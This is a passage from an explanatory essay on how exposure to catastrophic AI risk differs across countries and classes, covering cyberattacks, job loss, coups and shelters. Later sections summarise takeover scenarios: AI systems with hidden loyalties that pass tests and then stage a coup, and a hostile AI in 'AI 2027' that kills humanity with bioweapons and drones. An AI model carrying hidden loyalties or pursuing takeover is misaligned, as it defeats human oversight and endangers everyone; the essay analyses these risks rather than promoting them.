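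These attacks suggest that heavily digitised organisations are often the first to suffer, and that having alternatives limits the harm. They provide little evidence about who would die in a long outage, because neither has an established death toll and neither shut down a whole country's power or water for weeks. The outages in the Gulf in March 2026, after Iran's drone strikes on data centres, left millions of people unable to pay for things, but were also mostly an inconvenience. All of these disruptions happened where food and fuel were still arriving from elsewhere, which might not be true if many countries were attacked at once.

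### What 272 experts thought about vulnerability

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who was most vulnerable to AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people.

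The experts rated how vulnerable seven roles and 14 industries were to each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They counted both dependence on AI and the harm an actor would suffer as part of vulnerability.

AI users and the public had the highest ratings, and firms that supply computing power and data had the lowest. AI developers were in between, usually at 3 or 4, because they could face lawsuits, new rules or damage to their reputations. The experts thought suppliers of computing power and data were less well protected against cyberattacks, weapons and security flaws in AI systems than against most other risks. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres might have raised some ratings, but they happened after the study finished.

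The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable industries. One expert explained that AI is deeply embedded in critical decisions in these industries and that failures have immediate, large-scale consequences. Health care had a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Accommodation and food services, agriculture and manufacturing, and arts and entertainment had lower ratings, mostly 2 or 3, because they used less AI.

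Industries that use little AI had low ratings partly because the definition counts an industry as less vulnerable if it depends less on AI. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that less digitised places have less to lose. They also cover many harms besides death. Finance had higher ratings than agriculture, partly because of fraud, although a failure of agriculture would kill far more people than a failure of banks.

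The study rates roles and industries, not countries or rich and poor people. It groups a hospital in Geneva with a rural clinic in Chad, and an American grain company with a family that has two fields in Malawi. Nobody could use the ratings to decide whether someone in Malawi should receive a larger share of a windfall fund than someone in Switzerland. Even if Saeri and colleagues had asked about countries, many of their experts might have known little about how a clinic in Chad copes with a power cut, because 79% were from Europe or North America.

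The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21% if governments and organisations carried on as they were, and at 12% if they took practical, cost-effective measures. Both figures include purely financial catastrophes. They are worldwide estimates, so they don't show whether the measures would help every country equally. If mainly rich countries took the measures, the total risk would fall but the remaining risk would be more unequal.

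### Who got the best defences first

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to the public, because attackers could use it as easily as defenders. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations early access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks, all based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations had access.

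According to Chatham House, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had access too, and Anthropic had offered it to the European Union after talks. OpenAI similarly offered its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the European Commission and to security workers whose identity it had verified. Most other governments and central banks had access to neither model. Chatham House warned that they could come to depend on American firms for their security.

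Access widened during the year. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. Many ran power, water, health or communications services. These had been poorly represented in the first group, although their failure is more likely to kill people than a failure at a software firm. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency had also joined. ComplexDiscovery listed 14 countries where organisations had reportedly joined. Eight are in Europe, and the others are Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and New Zealand. None is in Africa or Latin America, and India is the only one that isn't rich, though the list may be incomplete.

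Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by this measure protects the most people per invitation, but it favours large countries and global firms. Azerbaijan has about 10 million people, so no company that served only Azerbaijan could come close to 100 million.

In October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access, which includes newer models such as Mythos 5.1. Organisations no longer need an invitation, but they still need a security team to apply, and a small water company may not have one.

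### Whether early patches protect everyone

The best reply to complaints about Project Glasswing is that its members were fixing software the whole world uses. A clinic in Nairobi and a bank in New York may both run Linux. When developers fix a flaw in Linux, the clinic can install the fix for free, even if it never had access to the model. Anthropic says that many of the members it added in June maintain software that organisations around the world rely on. Giving such developers a head start might protect poor countries better than giving every government the model. Giving the model to every government would also create more chances for somebody to steal or misuse it.

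This reply is right about flaws in shared software, provided people install the fixes. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that the attack exploited, but many organisations, including English hospitals, had not installed it. Some machines are too old to receive updates, and a hospital may be unable to switch off a scanner to update it, or may have no spare one on which to test the new software. Organisations with few technical staff are likely to be the slowest to install fixes.

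A software fix can increase the risk to anyone who doesn't install it. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the developers changed, and attack machines that still run the old version. As AI makes this faster, people will have less time to update safely.

Shared fixes also don't cover software that only one country or company uses. The accounting program that spread NotPetya was important in Ukraine but little known elsewhere. A developer in California has no reason to examine the billing system of a water company in Senegal, but an attacker with a capable AI model could do so with little effort.

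By June, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and Anthropic said the main difficulty was now checking, reporting and fixing them. The company expected many other AI companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. That would leave little time for fixes to reach the organisations that update most slowly.

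### A weakness in the world's cryptography

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages and passwords secret and lets a bank's computer confirm who is sending it instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. No single patch could fix the problem, and governments and companies began to respond to it that month.

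They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. US agencies made the discoveries public on 2 December without naming the affected systems, Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The newly discovered weaknesses don't affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography.

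Britain learned of the new encryption threat through its alliance with the United States. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the country's cybersecurity agency was told through classified channels. The agency's chief technology officer said the discovery was new and valid, but would not identify the algorithms involved. On 2 December, the Bank of England told lenders to adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible, according to *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (PYMNTS, 2026). *AI Threat* (Free Press Journal) reports that India's central bank has set up a committee to examine stronger protection for financial transactions and sensitive data. Countries without such alliances learned of the problem from public announcements that left out the details.

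Secrecy made sense because a full description would have helped attackers everywhere. But the NSA also spies on foreign communications, so early knowledge could help the United States attack other countries' systems as well as defend its own.

Although the weaknesses are secret, any bank or government can use the new standards that fix them, and most people will get them through ordinary updates to their phones and browsers. Finding every cash machine, smart card, power-station controller and government database that still uses the old cryptography, and replacing that cryptography without interrupting the service, is harder. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have some of the best engineers in the world, had expected to need several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. A government with few engineers and little money may take much longer, and until it finishes, its systems will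 be open to anyone who rediscovers the weaknesses.

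## Losing income and political power

AI could also ruin people's lives without killing them, by making their work worthless or by helping someone rule them without their consent. Savings and good government would protect people against some of these losses, but the worst could affect the rich too.

### When a loss is catastrophic

The formula for exposure needs a separate term for losses comparable to death. This term would cover destitution that left large numbers of people without enough food, shelter or medicine for years. It would also cover the permanent loss of any say over one's own life, where a person could no longer vote, strike, go to court or leave.

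*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes how job loss could turn into a catastrophe. Firms adopt AI widely, it pushes people out of paid work, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Many people would have to lose their wages at about the same time, with nothing to replace the money. Ordinary job loss would not be a catastrophe in this sense. An accountant who spends a year out of work and then takes a worse-paid job has suffered real harm, but can still eat, vote and look for a better job.

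Political losses are hard to compare because people start with different amounts of freedom. A Swiss voter has more say to lose than a North Korean farmer, so a fund that paid people according to the size of their loss would pay the Swiss voter more, which seems perverse. But the farmer could also lose the chance that the regime will fall one day. Azerbaijan has had presidents from one family since 1993, so the girl in the village might mainly lose the chance to live in a freer country later.

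### Two meanings of "exposed"

Economists who study AI and work use "exposed" differently, calling a job exposed if AI can do many of its tasks or help with them. This does not mean the worker will lose the job, let alone go hungry.

The best-known figures come from *Gen-AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024). It estimates that almost 40% of the world's jobs are exposed in this sense, with about 60% exposed in advanced economies, 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. Rich countries have the highest share because more of their people do mental work.

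Cazzaniga and colleagues thought about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies could benefit from AI. Society may insist on a human judge, for example, even if AI can draft the ruling. The other half, about 30% of all jobs in those countries, could suffer.

The IMF has hardly changed its figures since. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026), the IMF's head, still gave 40% for the world and 60% for advanced economies. In a report carried by allAfrica (2026), she gave 23% for low-income countries and attributed the lower figure to slower adoption of AI, not better protection. The original study attributed it to poor countries having fewer office jobs. The gap could close within a few years if slow adoption is the reason, but it could last until robots can do more manual work if the reason is the mix of jobs.

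In October 2026 Georgieva saw no effect of AI on the job market so far, although employers in Asia and the Pacific wanted about 10% fewer workers in highly exposed occupations. Another IMF paper, *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (2026), linked the spread of AI skills to lower employment in exposed jobs that AI does little to complement.

A worker in a poor country may be less likely to lose a job to AI but more likely to become destitute. If half of all exposed jobs disappeared, advanced economies would lose 30% of their jobs and low-income countries 13%, on the original figures. Suppose that one in 50 of the people who lost their jobs in advanced economies became destitute, and one in five in low-income countries. Then 0.6% of workers in advanced economies would become destitute, compared with 2.6% in low-income countries.

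Those rates of destitution are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a gap. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* points out that poor countries have weaker safety nets, more informal work and little public money for retraining. They could also lose jobs if foreign companies used AI for the call-centre and software work they now send to India and the Philippines. Cazzaniga and colleagues left such trade links out of their estimates.

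In poor countries, the benefits of AI may also come later than the job losses. A study of 135 countries by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, summarised by eTrade for all, found that even in poor countries, people whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, so AI can affect their jobs quickly. A family that eats what it grows has no wage to lose, but it may depend on money from a relative who works in a city.

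### Who could cope with losing a job

The most detailed recent evidence on who could cope with losing a job to AI is from the United States. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) scored 356 occupations on how well their workers could manage a change of job. Occupations score higher when their workers have more savings, have skills that transfer more easily, and live in areas with a higher density of jobs. They score lower when a larger share of their workers are 55 or over, since older workers find it harder to get new work.

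About 37.1 million US workers are in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations whose workers have an above-average ability to adapt, and 6.1 million are in occupations that rank in the bottom quarter for that ability. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 86% of those 6.1 million are women, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs.

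AI could affect about 60% of the work of both marketing managers and secretaries. But marketing managers are among the American workers best placed to find another job, while most secretaries are better placed than only 14% of the workforce.

These scores may be a poor guide to a catastrophe. They rely mainly on studies of local job losses, such as a factory closing while other employers nearby were still hiring. A marketing manager's skills transfer easily to other office jobs, but that doesn't help if AI takes those jobs too. Manning and Aguirre also used a measure of what AI models of GPT-4's generation could do, and current models can do far more.

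If most office work disappeared at once, people would have to rely on savings or the state. But a welfare state could run short of money, because governments get much of their revenue from taxes on wages. Georgieva warns that AI could erode this tax base. A government could tax AI profits instead, but that is easier in the United States, which has many of the leading AI firms, than in Portugal. So a generous welfare state is safest in a country that can tax the owners of AI or already owns some of the profitable assets.

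### When owning capital protects people

People who own shares, land or businesses would still have an income if wages collapsed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that American workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. If AI did all the work, nearly all of that money would go to the owners of capital unless governments shared it out.

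Suppose two neighbours each earn $50,000 a year in wages, and one also receives $8,000 a year from $200,000 of shares that pay 4%. If wages fell to zero while the shares tripled in value and still paid 4%, the shareholder would face hardship on $24,000 a year, and the neighbour would be destitute, with no income at all.

How well this works depends on how ownership changes. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish concentration, in which wealth and influence become more unequal, from permutation, in which people's future wealth depends less on their present wealth. In the table, three families together own 100 units of wealth, and each needs five units to live on.

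| What happens | Poorest family today | Middle family today | Richest family today | Who is destitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 30 | 60 | Nobody |
| Concentration | 1 | 4 | 95 | The poorest and middle families |
| Permutation | 60 | 10 | 30 | Nobody |
| Both | 95 | 1 | 4 | The middle and richest families |

Being rich today fully protects a family against concentration alone. Permutation alone costs the richest family half its wealth but leaves it comfortable. If both happen, today's richest family can end up destitute.

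The table keeps total wealth the same, but advanced AI might increase it enormously. If the economy grew fiftyfold, a family with 1% of the total would own the equivalent of 50 of today's units. Sharing would also be cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times, 5% of it could pay everyone $40,000 a year.

But growth does not create more land, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable even as the economy boomed. What people could buy would then depend on their wealth relative to other bidders, as it does for Curran's families competing for the safe houses on the hill. An investor whose shares had tripled in value could still be unable to afford food if the other bidders were a hundred times richer.

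Investors can partly protect themselves by owning a little of everything, but Bostrom and colleagues explain why this may fail. The public can't buy shares in many private companies, and secretive start-ups are even harder to invest in. Change could also come so fast that a new kind of asset makes most of its gains before ordinary investors notice it. A country that depends on one industry might be unable to switch in time.

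All these protections assume that somebody enforces property rights. A share is a legal claim, so it is worth nothing if the courts stop working or a new ruler ignores them. The people who have the most now are the most exposed to this kind of loss. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an extreme reshuffle in which everybody draws a new position in life at random. Nobody could insure against that, but the girl in Azerbaijan would probably gain from it, since most positions are better paid than hers.

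### Losing control by degrees

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling, a process they call gradual disempowerment. In their view, governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs staff and customers.

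Dependence on their citizens has limited even very bad governments, which tended to collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. If AI can do people's work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose business to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people.

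Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People may remain comfortable, living on investments, welfare or a basic income, but they have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich, because AI systems use the scarce resources and nobody maintains the supply chains people rely on.

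Owners of capital and citizens of generous states would lose least at first. People without capital or generous state support could become destitute while others still lived well. If the process continued, ownership would protect people only as long as they could enforce their claims against the AI systems and institutions running the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction, and that part of the risk would belong in the formula's shared term. Exposure could therefore start out very uneven and become nearly equal.

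Strong institutions might help most at the beginning, when politicians still need voters and voters can therefore demand taxes on AI profits and rules that keep people in charge of courts and armies. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put anyone who resists replacing people with AI at a disadvantage. A country that insisted on human officials and managers might fall behind one that didn't, so its institutions might only delay its people's loss of income and power unless other countries adopted similar rules.

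Oil states are a partial precedent, because oil money also lets a government manage without taxing its citizens heavily. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and remains one. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little political power. This suggests that the outcome depends partly on what institutions a country has before the money arrives. But these countries all still need human workers and soldiers, so they don't show what would happen if a state needed neither.

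*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, noting that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI has kept improving quickly, so that assumption looks reasonable for now. It is less certain that voters and governments would fail to act while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures in business, politics and culture would reinforce one another, and that nobody yet has a convincing plan to stop them.

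Many forecasts would also miss a slow loss of this kind. LEAP's forecasts of mass death, for example, would not count a population that lost all its influence over 30 years but survived.

### AI-enabled coups

Power could also pass to a few people very quickly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Coups have always needed many helpers, and soldiers or officials can stop one by refusing to take part, but AI could do their work instead.

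Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. The leaders of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that an army later buys. Military robots running those systems could pass every test and then carry out a coup. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, hack opponents and design weapons.

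Being close to the people in power would be unreliable protection, and only those who controlled the AI themselves would be secure. A dictator today has to reward generals, police chiefs and rich supporters because he needs their support. Bostrom and colleagues note that automated security could let a regime survive without support from wider elites, so its members could keep more of the country's wealth. A general whose soldiers had been replaced by robots would have little to bargain with, and the ruler might see him as a rival.

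Strong institutions could make a coup less likely. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers check AI systems for hidden loyalties and give several institutions access to the most capable ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Countries with independent courts, a free press and a competent civil service are better able to insist on such rules. But if a coup succeeded, the new rulers might abolish those institutions first.

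The first country at risk would probably be one with a leading AI company, such as the United States or China, so some fairly rich and powerful populations would be more exposed than most. But other countries might not be safe for long. Bostrom and colleagues consider the possibility that whoever controls the first superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. The girl in Azerbaijan could then be ruled from another country by people her own government could neither resist nor influence. Robot soldiers that a government bought abroad might also obey the seller instead.

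### Repression and war in the Global South

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) argues that poorer countries are more exposed to both dictatorship and war. AI agents could follow government critics around the clock, censor what they write and send them threats. A ruler could also order AI-controlled weapons to fire on protesters, knowing that the weapons would not refuse out of conscience.

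Abungu and colleagues think this danger is greater in the Global South because many countries there have recently had repressive governments and have few safeguards against a new one. About 25 of 45 African countries came under one-party or military rule between 1960 and 1980. Many countries in the Global South still lack laws to protect personal data or struggle to enforce them. Governments often deprive civil society groups of money or co-opt them, and citizens have little chance of challenging surveillance in corrupt courts.

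This history shows that rulers might want to use AI for repression, but not that they could do it well. A government that can't keep the electricity on will have trouble running a national network of cameras. Weak states could still buy surveillance systems from abroad, and these may need fewer skilled staff as AI improves. China, one of Abungu and colleagues' examples of AI surveillance, has a very capable state. The state capacity that can save lives in a pandemic can also make repression more thorough. Protection from repression depends on courts, elections and other limits on government power.

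Repression would count as a catastrophe only if it became permanent or killed very many people. Most dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, soldiers changed sides or supporters lost patience. In 1977 only four Latin American countries were free from dictatorship, and most of the others later became democracies. People living under a dictatorship might not get the same chance if it were enforced by AI that always obeyed, because some of the ways dictatorships have ended could disappear.

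Abungu and colleagues also expect AI to make wars in poorer countries more frequent and deadlier. In 2017 Africa had more than 50 armed conflicts in which no government took part. Autonomous drones, which are likely to get cheaper, could let small groups carry out attacks that used to need an army. Foreign governments are already accused of arming both sides in Sudan, and they could supply more advanced weapons in the same way, so poor countries would not have to develop their own.

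Deaths in such wars belong with the other deaths in the formula. They would be very unevenly spread, because families with passports and savings are much more likely to be able to leave a war zone than families without them. A severe regional war would also add much more to the exposure of people in Sudan than to the world average.

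## Whether shelters and remote refuges protect anyone

People can escape radiation, hunger and viruses by staying indoors, storing food or living far away. A refuge that kept them safe in a nuclear war might not protect them from a hostile AI, which, unlike those dangers, might search for survivors.

A shelter protects people for a limited time. A refuge is a place, such as a remote island, where a community could survive a catastrophe and go on supporting itself.

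### How long people would have to hide

Fallout is the easiest hazard to wait out. Its radiation drops to about a tenth with every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. After two days it is about a hundredth as strong as it was after one hour, and after two weeks about a thousandth, so two weeks of supplies can be enough for people in a basement away from the explosion.

Mendoza (2024) reports in *Sales of nuclear bunkers are soaring right now* that experts consider private bunkers basically useless in an atomic blast. That may be true near the explosion, but fallout can spread much further than the blast.

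A famine can last for years. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day needs about 200 kilograms of grain a year, so a family of four would need about four tonnes to get through five years without harvests. A rich family could easily afford that much grain, but might not be able to keep it if the neighbours were starving.

| Hazard | What people need | For how long | What is likely to fail first |
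|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fallout | Thick walls, water, clean air | About two weeks | Ventilation or water, if the shelter is crowded |
| Famine after a nuclear war | Stored food, or land that still produces crops | Several years | Food stores, or the owner's control of them |
| Pandemic | No contact with infected people | Months or years | Isolation, when somebody has to go out or come in |
| Long power failure | Water, heating, medicine | Weeks or months | Fuel for the generator |
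| Hostile AI | A hiding place, and everything needed to live there | Indefinitely | Secrecy |

### What rich people can buy

Private shelters vary widely in price. Douglas Rushkoff (2022) reports in *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* that one Texas company charged $40,000 for an 8-by-12-foot steel bunker and $8.3 million for one with a pool and a bowling lane. The Independent describes $3 million apartments in a former missile silo in Kansas, behind nine feet of reinforced concrete.

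Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has an underground shelter of more than 5,000 square feet at his compound in Hawaii. According to Fortune (2024), a *Wired* investigation found that the plans included separate energy and food supplies and what appeared to be a blast-resistant door. Zuckerberg said it was just a little shelter, like a basement.

Owners of shelters and remote refuges would still depend on other people. Rushkoff met five very rich men, at least two of them billionaires, who wanted advice on surviving a disaster. One had nearly finished a bunker and asked how he could keep control of his guards after the disaster. The guards would have no reason to obey him once his money was worthless, and they might choose their own leader. The men considered securing the food with locks only they could open, or making the guards wear disciplinary collars, but Rushkoff told them to start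 treating their guards as friends.

The men also considered using robots as guards and workers. This might avoid a mutiny over pay, but the owner would depend on AI for protection, which would not help if AI had caused the disaster.

A bunker also needs people who can repair the water filters, treat an infection and grow food. So if it worked, it would protect not only its owner but also some guards, engineers and doctors, who would get in more because of their jobs than their savings.

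Rushkoff thinks bunkers are very unlikely to save their owners, because sealed underground farms are fragile. If mould ruins a crop in an ordinary indoor farm, the farmer can buy new soil and plants, but nobody in a sealed bunker could. Small private islands have a similar weakness, because they rely on deliveries of food and spare parts. The fragility of underground farms is a good argument against planning to live in a bunker for years, but it has little force against a two-week stay, for which tinned food would be enough.

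JC Cole, a former head of the American chamber of commerce in Latvia, told Rushkoff that he worried less about armed gangs than about a woman with a baby asking for food at the gate. He wanted investors to pay $3 million each for places on guarded farms near New York. The farms would also be models for local food production, so that fewer people outside would go hungry. Nobody had invested when Rushkoff wrote about him.

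### Countries with a place for nearly everyone

A few governments provide shelter on a scale that no private company approaches.

| Country | Shelter places | Inhabitants | Places per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | About 9 million | About 9 million | 1.0 |
| Finland | About 4.8 million | 5.6 million | 0.86 |
| Sweden | About 7 million | 10.6 million | 0.66 |

Since the 1960s, Swiss law has required people who build homes to include a shelter or pay towards a public one. Finland requires shelters in large new buildings, and the owners must be able to get them ready within 72 hours. In peacetime people use them as storerooms, car parks and swimming pools.

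In these countries, access to shelters depends mainly on where someone lives, not on wealth or citizenship. A Portuguese cleaner in Zurich is entitled to a shelter place, just as a Swiss banker is. She may be better protected against fallout than a well-paid lawyer in Chicago, because the United States has no comparable programme and most Americans who want a modern shelter have to pay for it.

Wealth still affects which countries have shelters. Switzerland, Finland and Sweden are rich and have capable governments that kept paying for shelters, or at least kept the old ones, during decades of peace. People in poor countries can't use those shelters, even when they have spare places.

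Public shelters could greatly reduce deaths from bombing and fallout in the countries that have them, but they protect people only for days or weeks, and residents are generally expected to bring their own food. They would do little about a famine, in which Switzerland's short summers and reliance on imported food could matter more than its shelters.

### The best islands, and what they lack

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, have done much of the work on which islands could serve as refuges. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), they compared 20 island states and ranked Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland.

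Boyd and Wilson later asked which islands could keep a modern society going through a nuclear winter. In *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, they first looked for islands that could still feed their people after the largest war in the famine modelling by Xia and colleagues. Five passed: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

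They then compared islands on 13 criteria:

- supplies and industry: self-sufficiency in food and energy, infrastructure, communications, manufacturing, and access to trading partners
- society and government: social cohesion, social capital, political stability, education, health security, defence, and population size.

Australia again came first, New Zealand second and Iceland third. The ranking is rough because it averages indicators of very different importance. For example, the share of people who use the internet counts as much as the food supply.

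Australia grows far more food than it needs and produces about three times as much energy as it uses. But it is an ally of the United States and hosts the Pine Gap intelligence base, so it might be attacked in a nuclear war. Iceland is far enough north that a nuclear winter would cool it severely. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu have plenty of food but little industry.

New Zealand's main weakness is fuel. It has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its diesel, which farmers need for tractors and hauliers need to transport food. It also imports pesticides, farm machinery and many spare parts. In The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023), Wilson said New Zealanders would have enough to eat even if their harvests fell by 61%. But he warned of a "false security", because the end of world trade could cause society to collapse gradually.

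In October 2026 the New Zealand government extended an agreement to keep 550,000 barrels of diesel in reserve until August 2027. That is roughly nine days of normal national use, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand extends strategic diesel reserve to August 2027* (2026). The New Zealand Government's *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security* (2026) gives farming and food transport as reasons for holding it. If the government cut diesel use to a tenth of normal, the reserve would last about three months, plus however long the fuel companies' own stocks lasted, but a nuclear winter could last for years.

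No country does well against every hazard. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, eruptions, asteroids, pandemics, cyberattacks and other causes of widespread infrastructure failure. Australia appeared most often as a resilient place, but it would still need to import fuel and medicine. Features that help in one disaster can do harm in another. Isolation, for example, keeps a virus out but also blocks the engineers and spare parts needed to repair a power grid.

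Jehn and colleagues point out that much of this research comes from a small group that focuses on Australia and New Zealand. Boyd himself co-wrote the review. Places that few people have studied, such as Uruguay, may be nearly as good. The review also leaves out the danger of a hostile AI.

### Who could get into a refuge

Some of the people best placed to survive a famine or a pandemic are poor. Jehn and colleagues suggest that people in Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands could keep up traditional ways of life after a global catastrophe, because they grow plenty of food and much of their land is well above the sea. Unlike wealthy people elsewhere, they would not have to reach a refuge before flights stopped.

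The billionaire would also need permission to enter. When New Zealand closed its border during COVID-19, citizens could still return, but most foreigners could not enter even if they owned a house there. Wealth can help someone get citizenship in advance. In 2011 New Zealand gave citizenship to the American investor Peter Thiel, who had spent only 12 days in the country.

An engineered pathogen would be a harder test for islands than COVID-19 was, and closing the border would help much less if the pathogen could spread in wild birds. Large size and strict controls might partly make up for not being an island. Jehn and colleagues note that Western Australia and China both kept COVID-19 out for long periods.

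Isolated communities could keep a terrible pandemic from causing human extinction. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, led a small team that studied whether AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, though a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. His team thought an attacker could probably combine several pathogens to kill nearly everyone infected, but that the main obstacle would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off.

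### What AI leaders have said about bunkers

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was asked in October 2023 whether he had a bunker because of AI. He said he had "structures" but wouldn't call them a bunker, according to Business Insider. He added that none of this would help "if AGI goes wrong". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

In July 2025 Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that he had heavily reinforced concrete basements, but nothing he would call a bunker. Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid 'people dropping bombs again'* connects the remark to his worries about war. Altman also said he had been thinking he should build "a good version" of a bunker, according to Republic World (2025). This is compatible with what he said in 2023, because a bunker could help in a war even if it would be useless against a hostile AI.

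Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, also wanted protection from people. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) relays an account from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. In 2023 Sutskever reportedly told his team that OpenAI would build a bunker before releasing AGI, and that going into it would be optional. He thought governments would want the technology so badly that the scientists who made it would need protection.

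This shows that some of the people developing AI expect dangers they might need to hide from, and that they can get protection most people can't. It isn't evidence that shelters work, since neither Altman nor Sutskever has tested one in a disaster.

In a war over AI, for example, Altman might be safe in a reinforced basement while people who had no part in developing AI died. That would strengthen their claim to compensation.

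### Why a hostile AI might find everyone

The scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes an ending in which bunkers fail. In mid-2030 an AI releases a dozen biological weapons that quietly infect almost everyone, then sets them off with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

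By then the AI has an enormous robot economy and controls the world's governments and media. Searching every island and cellar would be slow and expensive for a human army, but not for an AI that could build as many drones as it needed. A bunker owner would also have bought equipment and hired builders, and probably left online records that could help the AI find the bunker.

An AI might kill people in shelters without searching for them. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would most likely use up the Earth's resources for some goal of its own and wipe out humanity in the process, as builders kill animals when they clear a forest.

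*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explainer by AISafety.info, argues that an AI might ignore remote communities at first because they posed no threat. But if it kept building factories and power stations, their waste heat could eventually make the planet too hot to live on. It might also block the sunlight or take the Earth apart for materials. Hiding places and stored food would be useless against any of these, so even the best refuge would only delay the deaths of the people in it.

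### Whether it could, and whether it would bother

These arguments assume that the AI has already won. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book counts whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions they leave open. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario gives advanced AI to the attacker but not to the defenders. He thinks a biological attack would be much less certain to succeed if people had comparable AI of their own.

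Vermeer and his team also found extinction very hard to bring about, though not impossible. An AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, get people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. They thought even launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. But a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, islands included.

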